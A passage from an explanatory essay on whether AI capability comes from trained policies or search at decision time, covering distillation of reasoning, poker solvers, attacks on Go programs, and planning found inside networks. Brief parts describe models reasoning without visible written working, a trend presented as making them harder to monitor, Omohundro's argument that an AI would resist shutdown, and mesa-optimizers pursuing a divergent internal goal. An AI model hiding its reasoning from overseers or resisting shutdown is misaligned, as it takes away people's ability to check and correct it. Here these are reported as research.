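In the first two tasks, the distilled model did better than the method it was trained on. This is possible because the researchers had filtered out many of that method's mistakes. On the mathematics problems, distillation did not help.

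One likely reason is that each calculation in a word problem often needs the result of the one before it, whereas a network can find the last letters of all the words at the same time. Each written step lets the model start another forward pass with an earlier result already in its input. Without the writing, the whole chain has to fit into a fixed number of layers. Complexity theory sets some formal limits on what can fit, but a model may fail well before it reaches them because it has not learned in training how to use the layers it has.

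A more gradual method worked better. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, first trained models to write out every step. They then removed a few words from the beginning of the reasoning, trained again, and repeated this until only the answer was left. At each stage, the model had to do only slightly more of the reasoning internally.

With this method, GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with little more than 100 million parameters, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99 percent accuracy without writing out intermediate steps. Ordinary training on questions and answers failed beyond four digits. The network was therefore large enough to multiply the longer numbers, but ordinary training could not find a function that did so.

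The results on school mathematics were more mixed. The language model Mistral 7B solved 38 percent of the problems when trained to answer directly, 51 percent after training that gradually removed the written reasoning, and 68 percent when it wrote the reasoning out. The method therefore recovered a little under half of the gain from writing out the reasoning. Word problems are probably harder to absorb than multiplication because they need different steps in different orders, while multiplication always follows the same procedure.

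### How hard a problem models can solve without writing

These experiments trained models for particular tasks. Other researchers have measured how well general-purpose models solve mathematics problems when they must answer immediately.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025) measures, in minutes of human work, the math problems that models can solve without writing out their reasoning. Greenblatt estimated how long each problem would take a typical participant in the AIME, a competition for strong American high school students. From the problems a model solved and missed, he worked out the length of problem it would get right half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, this was 3.5 minutes. The figure had been doubling about every nine months across successive models.

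The 3.5-minute figure is rough because Opus 4.5 estimated the human times and no one measured them. Errors in those estimates affect the growth rate less. If every estimate were twice as long as it should be, the true figure would be 1.75 minutes, but it would still double every nine months. But errors that differ between easy and hard problems would also affect the trend.

On a set of about 900 fairly easy competition problems, most of them from middle school competitions, Opus 4.5 solved 45 percent when it answered immediately and about 91 percent when it could reason at length first. At the end of 2025, then, a leading model still couldn't answer many questions in a single forward pass that it could solve with some working.

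The next measurements showed a large jump. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published them in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests had reached about 6 minutes. At one doubling every nine months, going from 6 minutes to 40 would take about two years. The institute and Greenblatt used different reference students, so their figures don't form a single trend, but the 6-minute and 40-minute figures both come from the institute's tests.

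This is strong evidence that models need written reasoning for fewer tasks than they used to, but weaker evidence that training has replaced decision-time compute, because a model can do extra computing without writing anything meaningful. The share of problems that Opus 4.5 solved immediately rose from 45 to 51 percent when each problem in the prompt was followed by the numbers from 1 to 300. The numbers were irrelevant to the problems, but they gave the network more places to carry out calculations before it had to answer.

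Astra may do something similar on a larger scale. Manton Reece, in *Astra* (2026), cites a report by The Information that the model passes information through the same block of layers several times before producing each piece of text. A network that loops four times through 20 layers does 80 layers' worth of sequential work. Sebastian Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), treats the design as a rumor. If the report is right, part of the jump may come from more hidden computation per answer, which still happens when the model answers and not during training. The looping need not be search, since a network can use more layers without generating and comparing candidates.

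### Shard theory and agents made of learned tendencies

Some researchers have a different reason to expect advanced AI to work mainly like a policy, based on how training shapes what an agent wants. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out this idea, called shard theory, in *The shard theory of human values* (2022). Reinforcement learning strengthens the computations that led to reward, in the kinds of situation where they did so. Pope and Turner argue that this builds up a collection of "shards", learned tendencies that become active only in some situations. They don't expect this process to produce an agent that searches all possible plans for the highest-scoring one.

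Turner and colleagues later studied a small network that fits this picture. It had learned to guide a mouse through mazes to cheese that was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout. They found 11 channels that tracked the cheese's location, and they could partly steer the mouse by changing the values in those channels. The network seemed to have two competing tendencies rather than a single goal.

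Results from a maze network with no planner attached are limited evidence about larger systems that can write out plans. Shard theory also leaves room for planning. A shard can favor a plan because of its predicted results, just as a person who likes coffee may plan a route past a café. The theory mostly rules out an exhaustive search that decides everything by one fixed score. An agent could fit the theory and still use much of its computing power for search, so the theory only partly supports the view that training can absorb most search.

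### Harder problems keep arriving

The main objection is that as fast policies improve, people want harder problems solved. Once a model can answer 40-minute problems immediately, its users will bring it problems that take days. An agent can usually do better by searching from its policy than by using the policy alone. In competitive settings, the performance needed to win rises even if the task stays the same, because a chess network good enough to beat every human can still lose to a copy of itself that searches.

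Unsolved problems also have no solutions to train a policy on, so training helps with them only if solving easier problems happens to teach the right method. Ginsberg made an early version of this argument. He accepted preparing for every reasonably likely situation, but wrote that when something unlikely enough happens, an agent must either plan again or stay limited by its designers' initial decisions.

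Defenders of the view can reply that most decisions are far from the frontier. In tasks such as reading an address or walking across a room, improvement beyond a certain level hardly matters, and a policy that reaches that level no longer needs search. A problem at the frontier needs search only until someone solves it. Training can then absorb the solution and often the method behind it, much as Soar's chunking turned the results of its searches into rules, so the problem stays easy as the frontier moves on.

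How much search this leaves depends on whether one counts decisions or compute. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, 990 with a policy that uses one unit of compute each and 10 with a search that uses 10,000 units each. Search accounts for 1 percent of the decisions and 99 percent of the compute. If further training let the policy handle five of those ten decisions, the agent could cut its compute almost in half or use the freed compute to search longer on the other five.

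The view is therefore most convincing as a claim that the share of decisions needing search can keep shrinking. It is much less convincing as a claim about the share of compute, and it applies little to the hardest problem an agent faces at any given time. The agent could train further on that problem, but this training would count as decision-time compute because it would happen after the problem arrived.

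## The view that strength comes from search at the moment of decision

If an agent's hardest problems always need fresh computation, its strength may come mostly from that computation. A learned policy repeats and generalizes what worked before. It may fail in a situation unlike any in its training, it keeps pursuing the old goal after the goal changes, and an opponent who finds one of its mistakes can exploit it repeatedly. Search works out the consequences of the options in the current situation. On this view, training still matters, but mainly because it determines which options search examines first.

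Noam Brown is a prominent advocate of this view. He built poker programs with Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University and later worked on reasoning models at OpenAI. In an interview with Imbue (2023), he observed that language model researchers were scaling up training while the computation used for each answer stayed fixed. His poker work had instead scaled up the computation used for each decision.

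### Poker programs that re-solve the game during play

In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players with hidden cards bet over four rounds and can choose almost any bet size. The game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. In January 2017, Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands. In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017), Brown and Sandholm explain how Libratus combined preparation with search.

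Before the match, Libratus computed a strategy, called the "blueprint", for a simplified version of the game that treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few bet sizes. It did this by playing against itself with a method called counterfactual regret minimization. After a simulated hand, the program calculates how much more it would have won with each alternative at each of its decisions. It adds these differences, called regrets, to running totals and then favors the actions with the highest totals. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

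Libratus played the first two betting rounds from a stored strategy. From the third round on, it solved the rest of the hand again in finer detail, and repeated this after every bet by the opponent. Suppose the stored strategy covers bets of $100 and $200, and the opponent bets $150. Earlier programs rounded such a bet to one of the sizes in their stored strategies, but Libratus computed a reply to $150.

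Brown and Sandholm compared rounding with re-solving in a smaller poker game. One player could bet half, three quarters or all of the pot, while the other had prepared only for half and all. When the second player rounded three-quarter bets to a prepared size, a perfect opponent could gain 1,465 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand from its mistakes. The best form of re-solving reduced this to 119.

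Search at the moment of decision is harder in games with hidden information than in chess. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which only the first player sees how a coin landed. She can sell the coin, which gains her 50 cents if it shows heads and loses her 50 cents if it shows tails, or she can let the second player guess, which wins her a dollar if he is wrong and loses her a dollar if he is right. His best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time, which makes selling and letting him guess equally good for her whichever side the coin shows. If the two selling prices were swapped, he should guess heads three quarters of the time. The guessing stage is the same in both versions, so a search that examined only that stage could not determine how often he should guess heads.

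Libratus therefore used its blueprint to estimate what the opponent could expect to win with each possible hand. When it re-solved part of the game, it gave the opponent an imaginary option to leave and collect that amount. The new strategy had to avoid giving the opponent much more than the estimate.

### Searching on a laptop

Solving a poker hand to the end takes too long in the early rounds. A chess program can stop after a few moves and score the position, but a poker position has no single score, because its value depends on how the opponent adapts. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if a player assumes that the opponent will always choose evenly among the three options, every choice is worth zero. Always playing rock then looks as good as any other strategy, but the opponent can switch to paper and win every time.

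In *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018) stop the search partway through a poker hand and let the simulated opponent choose among several ways of playing the rest. One way follows the blueprint, and others fold, call or raise more often than the blueprint does. They built this into a program, Modicum, and tested it against two competition winners, Baby Tartanian8 and Slumbot, which looked up all their moves in precomputed tables. The results are in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand.

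| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −57 | −11 |
| Search with one assumed continuation | −10 | −1 |
| Search with several continuations | +6 | +11 |

With search, Modicum went from losing to both opponents to beating them by narrow but statistically significant margins. The simpler search produced most of the gain against Baby Tartanian8, but Modicum needed the version that modeled the opponent better to win.

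Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm presented in 2019, extended the approach to six players. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that it mostly followed its blueprint in the first betting round and searched after that. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* reports that its search, like Modicum's, limited each simulated player to four continuations. According to Facebook AI, which took part in the work, Pluribus won about $5 a hand against five professionals at a time, if each chip is worth a dollar.

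The hardware shrank quickly. A core hour is one processor core running for one hour. Published figures for Libratus vary, and the higher ones come from Carnegie Mellon University.

| Program | Preparation | Hardware during play |
|---|---|---|
| Baby Tartanian8 | about 2 million core hours | table lookup |
| Libratus | 3 to 15 million core hours | 1,200 to 1,400 cores |
| Pluribus | 12,400 core hours (about $144) | 28 cores |
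| Modicum | 700 core hours | 4 cores |

### How much training the search was worth

In a 2024 TED talk, Brown said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds improved it as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Notes to a later interview with Brown, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, equate one unit of decision-time compute with a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in size. Both estimates are rough, and they differ by a factor of ten or more.

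Modicum provides a more direct comparison. With search, it beat Baby Tartanian8, a program whose preparation had used about 2,900 times as many core hours. Some of that ratio may reflect better methods of preparation, since Baby Tartanian8 was two years older. But without search, Modicum's blueprint lost clearly to Baby Tartanian8, so better preparation cannot explain the win by itself.

Matches against people also suggest that search adds strength, though they don't isolate its effect. An earlier Carnegie Mellon program, Claudico, relied mainly on a precomputed strategy and lost to professionals in 2015 by 91 mbb a hand, according to Brown's lecture slides for Stanford (2026). Libratus won by 147 mbb a hand two years later, but it had a better precomputed strategy as well as better search.

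Poker also suits search unusually well because the rules give the program a perfect world model, a hand ends after a few bets, and the program can calculate exactly what each outcome pays.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

If search makes up for what a policy has not learned, it should protect a program from an opponent who exploits gaps in the policy. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which combines a neural network with AlphaZero-style tree search. They froze KataGo and trained an attacker to beat it, using about 14 percent of the compute that had gone into training KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network to predict its replies.

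The attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture. Otherwise, the attacker plays poorly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time without computer help.

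Tseng, McLean and colleagues later tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In the first, KataGo's developer had added ring positions to the program's training. For the second, the researchers put another copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns learning. For the third, they trained a new program with a transformer in place of KataGo's usual type of network. They then trained or adapted attackers against each defended program. The table shows the attackers' success against the original program and the three defended ones. A "visit" is one simulated line of play in the search.

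| Go program | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | no search | 100% |
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original KataGo | 1 million | 82% |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

More search helped the original program, but slowly. It still lost most of its games at 10 million visits per move, which takes more than an hour even on high-end consumer hardware. Search repaired some other weaknesses much more easily. Another attacker's win rate against the nine-round defender fell from 81 percent at 512 visits to 4 percent at 4,096.

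A likely reason for the difference is that KataGo's search, like AlphaZero's, relies on its network to choose and evaluate lines of play. If the network evaluates rings incorrectly, search will correct the error only when it reaches positions close enough to the capture for the network to evaluate them properly, and the network may direct little of the search to those lines.

With more training, KataGo could defend against particular attacks using far less compute at decision time. After it practiced on ring positions, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version that used only 32 visits per move. But a variant of the attacker, trained further, won 47 percent of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, so neither search nor training had removed the weakness completely.

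### Planning with a learned world model

Go and poker programs are given the rules, but most agents have to learn how their world works. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argued in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that such agents should learn a world model by observation and plan with it. The agent uses the model to predict the results of different action sequences, then chooses the sequence with the lowest cost. The model predicts abstract features instead of every pixel, so it can leave out irrelevant details such as the movement of leaves. Since the goal is part of the cost, the agent can take on a new goal without learning a new policy.

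LeCun proposed a hybrid design. It relies on planning for new tasks and handles familiar ones in a fast mode, using a policy trained on the results of planning.

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, compared planning of this kind with five methods that learn policies. LeCun was one of the researchers. All six methods learned from recorded movements with no rewards attached, in simple simulated worlds where a dot moves through rooms or mazes. The planner learned to turn each image into a list of numbers, z, and to predict how an action changes z. It then looked for the actions that minimized

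cost = the sum, over the steps of the plan, of the distance between the predicted z and the goal's z

It normally planned again after every step.

The policies did better than the planner when there was plenty of good data. With 3 million recorded steps in a world of two rooms joined by a door, they reached the goal in 86 to 100 percent of trials, compared with 80 percent for the planner. The planner did better when data was scarce, and succeeded almost half the time after training on a few thousand steps.

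Its advantage was clearest when the maze or the task changed. After training on only five maze layouts, it was the only method that reliably solved new ones, although every method could master a single fixed layout. To make it run away from a pursuer instead of toward a goal, the researchers only had to reverse the sign of the cost. It escaped more often than the one policy method they could also adapt to this task.

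But in one test, a policy method was better than planning at combining old experience in new ways. When none of the recorded paths went through the door, the planner's success rate fell to 34 percent. Four of the five policy methods did worse, at 8 to 26 percent, but the fifth still succeeded every time. It had learned a representation in which distance reflects the number of steps between two places, and a policy for moving in any direction within it. Planning also made evaluation about 100 times slower, and the researchers caution that the results may not carry over to physical robots.

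### The pure optimizer in writing on AI risk

Some earlier writing on advanced AI described agents that do almost nothing but search. The purest example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will keep choosing in the same way. No computer can run AIXI. Hutter also defined a version that considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for at most t steps, but one decision takes on the order of t × 2ˡ steps. For programs of 100 bits, about as much as a dozen letters of text, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰.

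Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described intelligence in terms of optimization without requiring any particular mechanism. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he proposed measuring how small a target an agent hits. An agent exerts k bits of optimization if only one in 2ᵏ possible outcomes is at least as good, by its own preferences, as the one it achieves. A policy that reliably hit the same target as a search would score just as highly.

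Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that unless its designers took care to prevent it, even a robot built to play chess would resist being switched off and try to acquire resources, because both would help it win more games. The argument assumes that the robot chooses actions for their predicted effects, including effects outside the game. A policy that only maps chess positions to moves could not predict that staying switched on would help it win.

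These writers knew that real machines have limits. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an ideal agent that weighs every possibility, noted that it would need far too much computation, and presented AI research as an effort to find shortcuts to it. The ideal helps explain why a very capable agent might pursue its goal in ways its designers didn't expect. It is little help in working out how an agent with limited compute should divide its effort, because it uses none of the shortcuts.

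### When the world model is wrong

The accuracy of a search's predictions limits how good its decisions can be. If a world model predicts each step correctly 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will predict every step of a 20-step plan correctly only 36 percent of the time.

Comparing more plans can lead to a worse decision. Suppose every plan is really worth 50 points, and the agent's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. The best-looking plan out of 100 will seem worth about 75 points on average, and the best-looking out of 10,000 about 89. Both are still worth 50, so the longer search has only found a larger error. If all the plans are equally good, this only wastes compute. But if the largest errors are in the estimates for strange and risky plans, a longer search is more likely to pick one of them.

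*Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Pouplin and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem in agents that use a language model as the world model. The language model suggests actions, predicts what each would do and estimates the value of the result. After each attempt at a task, the agent writes down short facts it has learned, such as the location of a hole in a frozen lake, and uses them in later predictions. The table shows total reward in three of the paper's five test environments.

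| Agent | Frozen lake | Crafting game | Household task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lookahead, no facts (ReAct) | −265 | 92 | 12.6 |
| Lookahead, no facts (Tree-of-Thought) | −56 | 51 | 1.0 |
| Lookahead, no facts (RAP) | −83 | 1 | 5.6 |
| Facts, no lookahead | 20 | 150 | 4.7 |
| Facts and lookahead | 32 | 150 | 21.3 |

Lookahead without facts gave mixed results. Tree-of-Thought beat the simple agent on the frozen lake but did worse in the other four environments, while RAP did better in three and worse in two. On the lake, facts accounted for most of the improvement, which makes sense because a search without the locations of the holes may plan a route into one. In the household task, facts helped only when combined with lookahead. The margins of error are wide and the agents differ in other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of search depth. However, Holt and colleagues report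 from separate tests that unguided lookahead can reduce performance.

Unguided search is impractical even with a perfect model. With four options at each step, looking three steps ahead means examining 64 sequences, but looking 20 steps ahead means examining about a trillion. In one of Brown and colleagues' poker experiments, solving to the end of the game would have made the problem about 10,000 times larger than stopping after the first betting round.

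### How much preparation the searching programs needed

All the successful programs here used some preparation, but the amount varied enormously. KataGo's training took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor, and its network can compete with top professionals even without search. Modicum's preparation took 700 core hours, or about a week on its own four-core machine. With that little preparation it beat the best precomputed strategies, so search can greatly reduce the preparation an agent needs.

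Sobal and colleagues' planner comes closest to the pure version of the view, since it had no learned policy and found its actions by sampling. It still had to learn its world model and its measure of distance to the goal. Sampling was also practical because each action consisted of only two numbers.

The poker programs' strength is hard to credit to search alone. Modicum's blueprint lost to both competition winners when it played without search, but the search needed the blueprint to estimate what a position was worth at the point where the search stopped.

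## The view that the division is not a real one

Some researchers doubt that amortized policies and explicit search are two separate things. Even a program built around search, like Modicum, can be hard to divide into preparation and deliberation. Psychologists have found that the features attributed to each kind of thinking, fast or slow, often don't occur together. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks have found planning in policies that nobody designed to plan. A language model's written reasoning comes from the same network as its immediate answers.

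### Twenty questions with nature

Newell (1972), in *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, complained that psychologists organized their research around either-or questions. He listed 24 of them, including nature versus nurture, serial versus parallel processing, and conscious versus unconscious. Each experiment was supposed to settle one question so that the field could move on to the next, as in the game of 20 questions. Newell thought the questions almost never got settled. For example, after 18 years and hundreds of papers, psychologists were still proposing new explanations of how people recall items played to both ears at once.

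He blamed this partly on people using different methods for the same task. Suppose half the people in an experiment remember an answer in one second and the other half work it out in nine. The average is five seconds, and a psychologist who saw only the average might invent a process to explain it, even though nobody took five seconds. Newell wanted researchers to find out which method each person was using, and to build complete models that perform a whole task, including the rules that determine which mental operation comes next.

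His warning applies to anyone who asks whether a mind relies on intuition or on search, but it applies less to his later chart of preparation and deliberation, where every system can have some of each.

### Features that do not go together

Theories that divide thinking into two kinds usually define them by paired features. They describe fast thinking, often called System 1 or Type 1, as unconscious, automatic, effortless and prone to bias, and slow thinking, called System 2 or Type 2, as conscious, controlled, effortful and logical. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul objected in 2009 that these features do not reliably occur together. A practiced typist, for example, types quickly and with little effort, but does so on purpose and can stop at will. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer pointed out in 2011 that six features with two possible values each can combine in 2⁶, or 64, ways, and that a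 strict two-system theory allows only two of them.

Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, focus on whether a process is conscious, efficient, intentional and controllable. They argue that nobody has shown these four features to be correlated, that there are good reasons to expect no correlation, and that the features are incoherent. They conclude that psychologists should abandon the two types.

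Evans and Stanovich, two leading defenders of the distinction, had already conceded part of this in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013). They agree that the long lists are misleading, and they have stopped using the names System 1 and System 2, partly because fast thinking involves many different systems. They define Type 2 thinking as thinking that needs working memory, the small store that holds information while a person works on it, and that can simulate hypothetical situations while keeping them separate from beliefs about the real one. Type 1 processes run automatically once triggered. Differences in speed, awareness and accuracy are typical of the two types but do not define them. Fast responses can be very accurate when a person has had good practice, and are least accurate when someone else, such as an advertiser, arranges the cues to exploit them.

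Their evidence includes experiments that set logic against belief. In one study, people judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises:

- No addictive things are inexpensive.
- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
- Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

People accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions 71 percent of the time, but valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions only 56 percent of the time. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer replied that such results show a conflict between two rules, which a single kind of process could produce. Evans and Stanovich accept that the conflict alone proves little. But when people have to hurry or hold something else in memory, they rely more on belief and less on logic. If the pressure only made the task harder, people should guess more, and both belief and logic should influence their answers less.

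In 2018 Evans, Stanovich and three colleagues replied to Melnikoff and Bargh that a two-process theory needs only one defining difference between the processes. Melnikoff and Bargh responded that a feature unrelated to any other feature predicts nothing. They also quoted recent passages in which their critics still described one type of process as fast and undemanding and the other as slow and demanding. It is fair to ask for predictions, and any definition of the division between policies and search should yield some. Evans and Stanovich's definition does, because it implies that filling working memory will harm some kinds of thinking much more than others.

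### Correct answers in three seconds

*Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) is the most direct test of the link between slow thinking and correct answers. In the standard theory, a person faced with a misleading problem first thinks of the tempting answer and may then correct it by deliberating, so people who answer correctly should usually have thought of the wrong answer first.

In one of their four experiments, 104 people answered 16 short problems online. Half were logic problems like the one about cigarettes, and half were about probability. In a typical probability problem, participants read that a study includes clowns and accountants, and that "L", a person picked at random from it, is funny. They then learn that there are 5 clowns and 995 accountants, and have to say whether L is more likely to be a clown or an accountant. The stereotype suggests a clown, but accountants outnumber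 clowns 199 to 1, so "accountant" is right unless funny people are more than 199 times as common among clowns as among accountants. For comparison, the numbers and the stereotype pointed to the same answer in half of the problems.

Participants had three seconds to give their first answer. Bago and De Neys based this limit on 52 other people, who were asked only to read the problems and click on any answer. This took them 2.9 seconds on average for the probability problems and 2.6 for the logic problems. Participants then saw the problem again and could take as long as they liked to give a second answer. They rated their confidence in both answers.

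Bago and De Neys found that people often gave the correct answer first, quickly and with high confidence, even when a stereotype or a believable conclusion suggested a different one. The results hardly changed across the four experiments, some of which also burdened participants' memory with a second task. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning*, which summarizes this research, reports that the vast majority of people who were right after reflection had been right from the start. Reflection still had some use, and people's confidence was the kind of signal a hybrid needs to trigger it. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, people who were less confident in their first answer were more likely to think longer and to change it.

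The three-second limit cannot completely rule out deliberation. Reading times varied a lot, with a standard deviation of nearly two seconds, so fast readers had time left to think. *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* reports that some critics suspect people in such studies respond to the content or format of the problems rather than their logic. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* cites experiments in which people rated how much they liked statements and tended to prefer logically valid ones. The preference was weaker when they had less working memory available, so some apparent intuitions about logic may depend on slower thinking.

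If the finding holds, it weakens the idea that fast answers are biased and slow ones logical, but it does much less to weaken the distinction between prepared and freshly computed answers. *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* gives the example of adults who can say what half of $100 is in a split second. Most of them once had to work it out. A well-trained policy should likewise give many correct answers immediately.

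### Stored values and plans

Neuroscientists hoped that reinforcement learning would supply a more precise version of the two systems. A *model-free* learner stores an estimate of how rewarding each action has been, much like an amortized policy. A *model-based* learner uses a world model to work out what each action would lead to, which is a form of explicit search. *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* (Collins and Cockburn, 2020) illustrates the difference with a student who walks to the cafeteria for lunch and finds a stand offering delicious samples from a new café. The next day, a model-based learner would plan a route to the café. A model-free learner would return to the cafeteria, because going there had led to good food.

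The definitions are exact, but it is hard to tell the two kinds of learner apart by their behavior. A model-free learner can seem to plan if its stored values depend on recent events as well as on the current situation. A planner that forgets to update its goal, or uses an outdated map, can seem to act from habit. This problem arises even in the two-stage choice task, which researchers designed to distinguish the two.

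Collins and Cockburn also argue that neither model-based nor model-free learning is a basic component of the mind. Planning needs a world model, a way to value outcomes, a procedure for looking ahead and a rule for choosing, and a model-free learner needs some of the same parts. A planner can look a few steps ahead and then use a stored value, as Shannon's chess program did with its point count. An animal may also go over past experience between decisions or during sleep, which can improve its stored values.

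This last case shows that the usual contrast combines two separate differences: whether a learner has a world model and when it computes. All four combinations are possible.

| | Computing before the question | Computing after the question |
|---|---|---|
| With a world model | Imagined practice that updates stored values | Tree search |
| Without a world model | Learning from rewards actually received | Drawing several answers from a policy and taking the most common one |

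An experiment that shows an animal has a world model therefore doesn't show that it searches when it makes a decision.

### A Sokoban player that learned to plan

The doubts from psychology mostly concern how people label behavior. With a neural network, researchers can look at the computation itself, and some of their findings are harder to fit into the division.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small board. The player cannot pull, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by reinforcement over 250 million moves. It had no planning program or separate world model. Its memory held 32 numbers for each square in each of its three layers, and it updated this memory three times before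 every move.

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. To look for plans, they used linear probes, very simple classifiers that try to predict something from a network's internal activity. One probe predicted, for each square, the direction in which the player would next push a box off it: up, down, left, right or never. Another predicted the direction of the player's own next step onto the square. If g is the list of 32 numbers for a square, the probe learns a list wₖ for each possible answer k and computes

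score of answer k = wₖ · g

The probe's prediction is the answer with the highest score. Each probe has only 160 adjustable numbers, too few to solve the puzzle by itself. Probes given the board instead of the network's memory did far worse, so the network's activity must already have contained much of the information.

When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. From one update to the next, the routes grew in parallel, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Sometimes the network dropped a blocked route and replaced it with a longer one. These examples depend on the researchers' interpretation, and a network could hold such information without using it.

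They therefore edited the plans. They built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which one box could reach its target by a short or a long route. Without edits, the network chose the short route. They added the list wₖ for "never" to the network's memory for squares on the short route, and the list for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with untrained, random probes.

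| Layer edited | Player takes long path: trained probe | Random probe | Box takes long route: trained probe | Random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Random edits sometimes worked, but their success varied widely from probe to probe. The trained ones worked much more often, and in the published examples, the rest of the plan changed to fit the edit. This is strong evidence that the network uses the plans to choose its moves.

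The researchers also made the network stand still for five steps at the start of a level, which gave it 15 extra updates. During those updates, the probes became better at predicting what it would later do, as one would expect if it was improving its plan. Among copies of the network saved at different points in training, those that represented their plans more clearly tended to solve more additional levels when given extra time. That correlation is weaker evidence than the edits, because many abilities improve together during training. In 2024, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues found that a similar Sokoban network had learned to pace in circles in difficult positions, which gave it more updates before it had to commit to a push.

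Sokoban may be unusually favorable for learning to plan. The network's memory has the same layout as the board, which makes it easy to extend a route square by square. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a small version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban network without this kind of memory. They leave open whether ordinary networks learn to plan in other environments.

### Look-ahead in chess and learned optimizers

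A chess network that plays without search also seems to look ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. In positions where the best first move depends on a particular follow-up, they replaced the network's activity on one square at a time with its activity from a slightly altered position. Replacing the activity on the square where the player's second move would land often disrupted the network's choice of first move unusually strongly. A simple probe could identify that second move with 92 percent accuracy in positions with a single best line of play.

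Diogo Cruz extended this work in 2025 and found traces of moves up to seven ahead and signs that the network considers more than one line. How far ahead it looked depended heavily on the position. These findings make it unlikely that the network only matches positions to moves. They are weaker evidence of search than the Sokoban results, because a network could recognize a familiar sequence of moves as a whole without comparing it with alternatives.

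Evan Hubinger and colleagues had discussed this possibility in general terms in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training is itself a search for network settings that score well on a training objective, and they asked what would happen if the settings it found made the network a searcher too. They called such a network a "mesa-optimizer", and defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. They expected training to favor mesa-optimizers on varied tasks, where a compact search procedure can replace many separate rules.

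They were mainly concerned about safety. The objective inside the network might agree with the one used in training on every training example, then diverge from it in a new situation. A capable search would then pursue the wrong goal effectively.

The Sokoban network comes close to meeting their definition, since it forms plans, revises them and acts on them. But nobody has yet identified an objective inside it that scores the plans. The maze network that Turner and colleagues studied looks more like a set of competing tendencies. Researchers trained both networks by reinforcement learning without a planner, so the training method is a poor guide to whether a network searches.

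These discoveries rule out any definition of explicit search that requires a separate planning program, but the planning still takes computation. The Sokoban network plans after it receives the puzzle, needs several updates to do so, and plans better with more of them. A chess network can look ahead only as far as its fixed number of layers allows.

### When the policy writes the search

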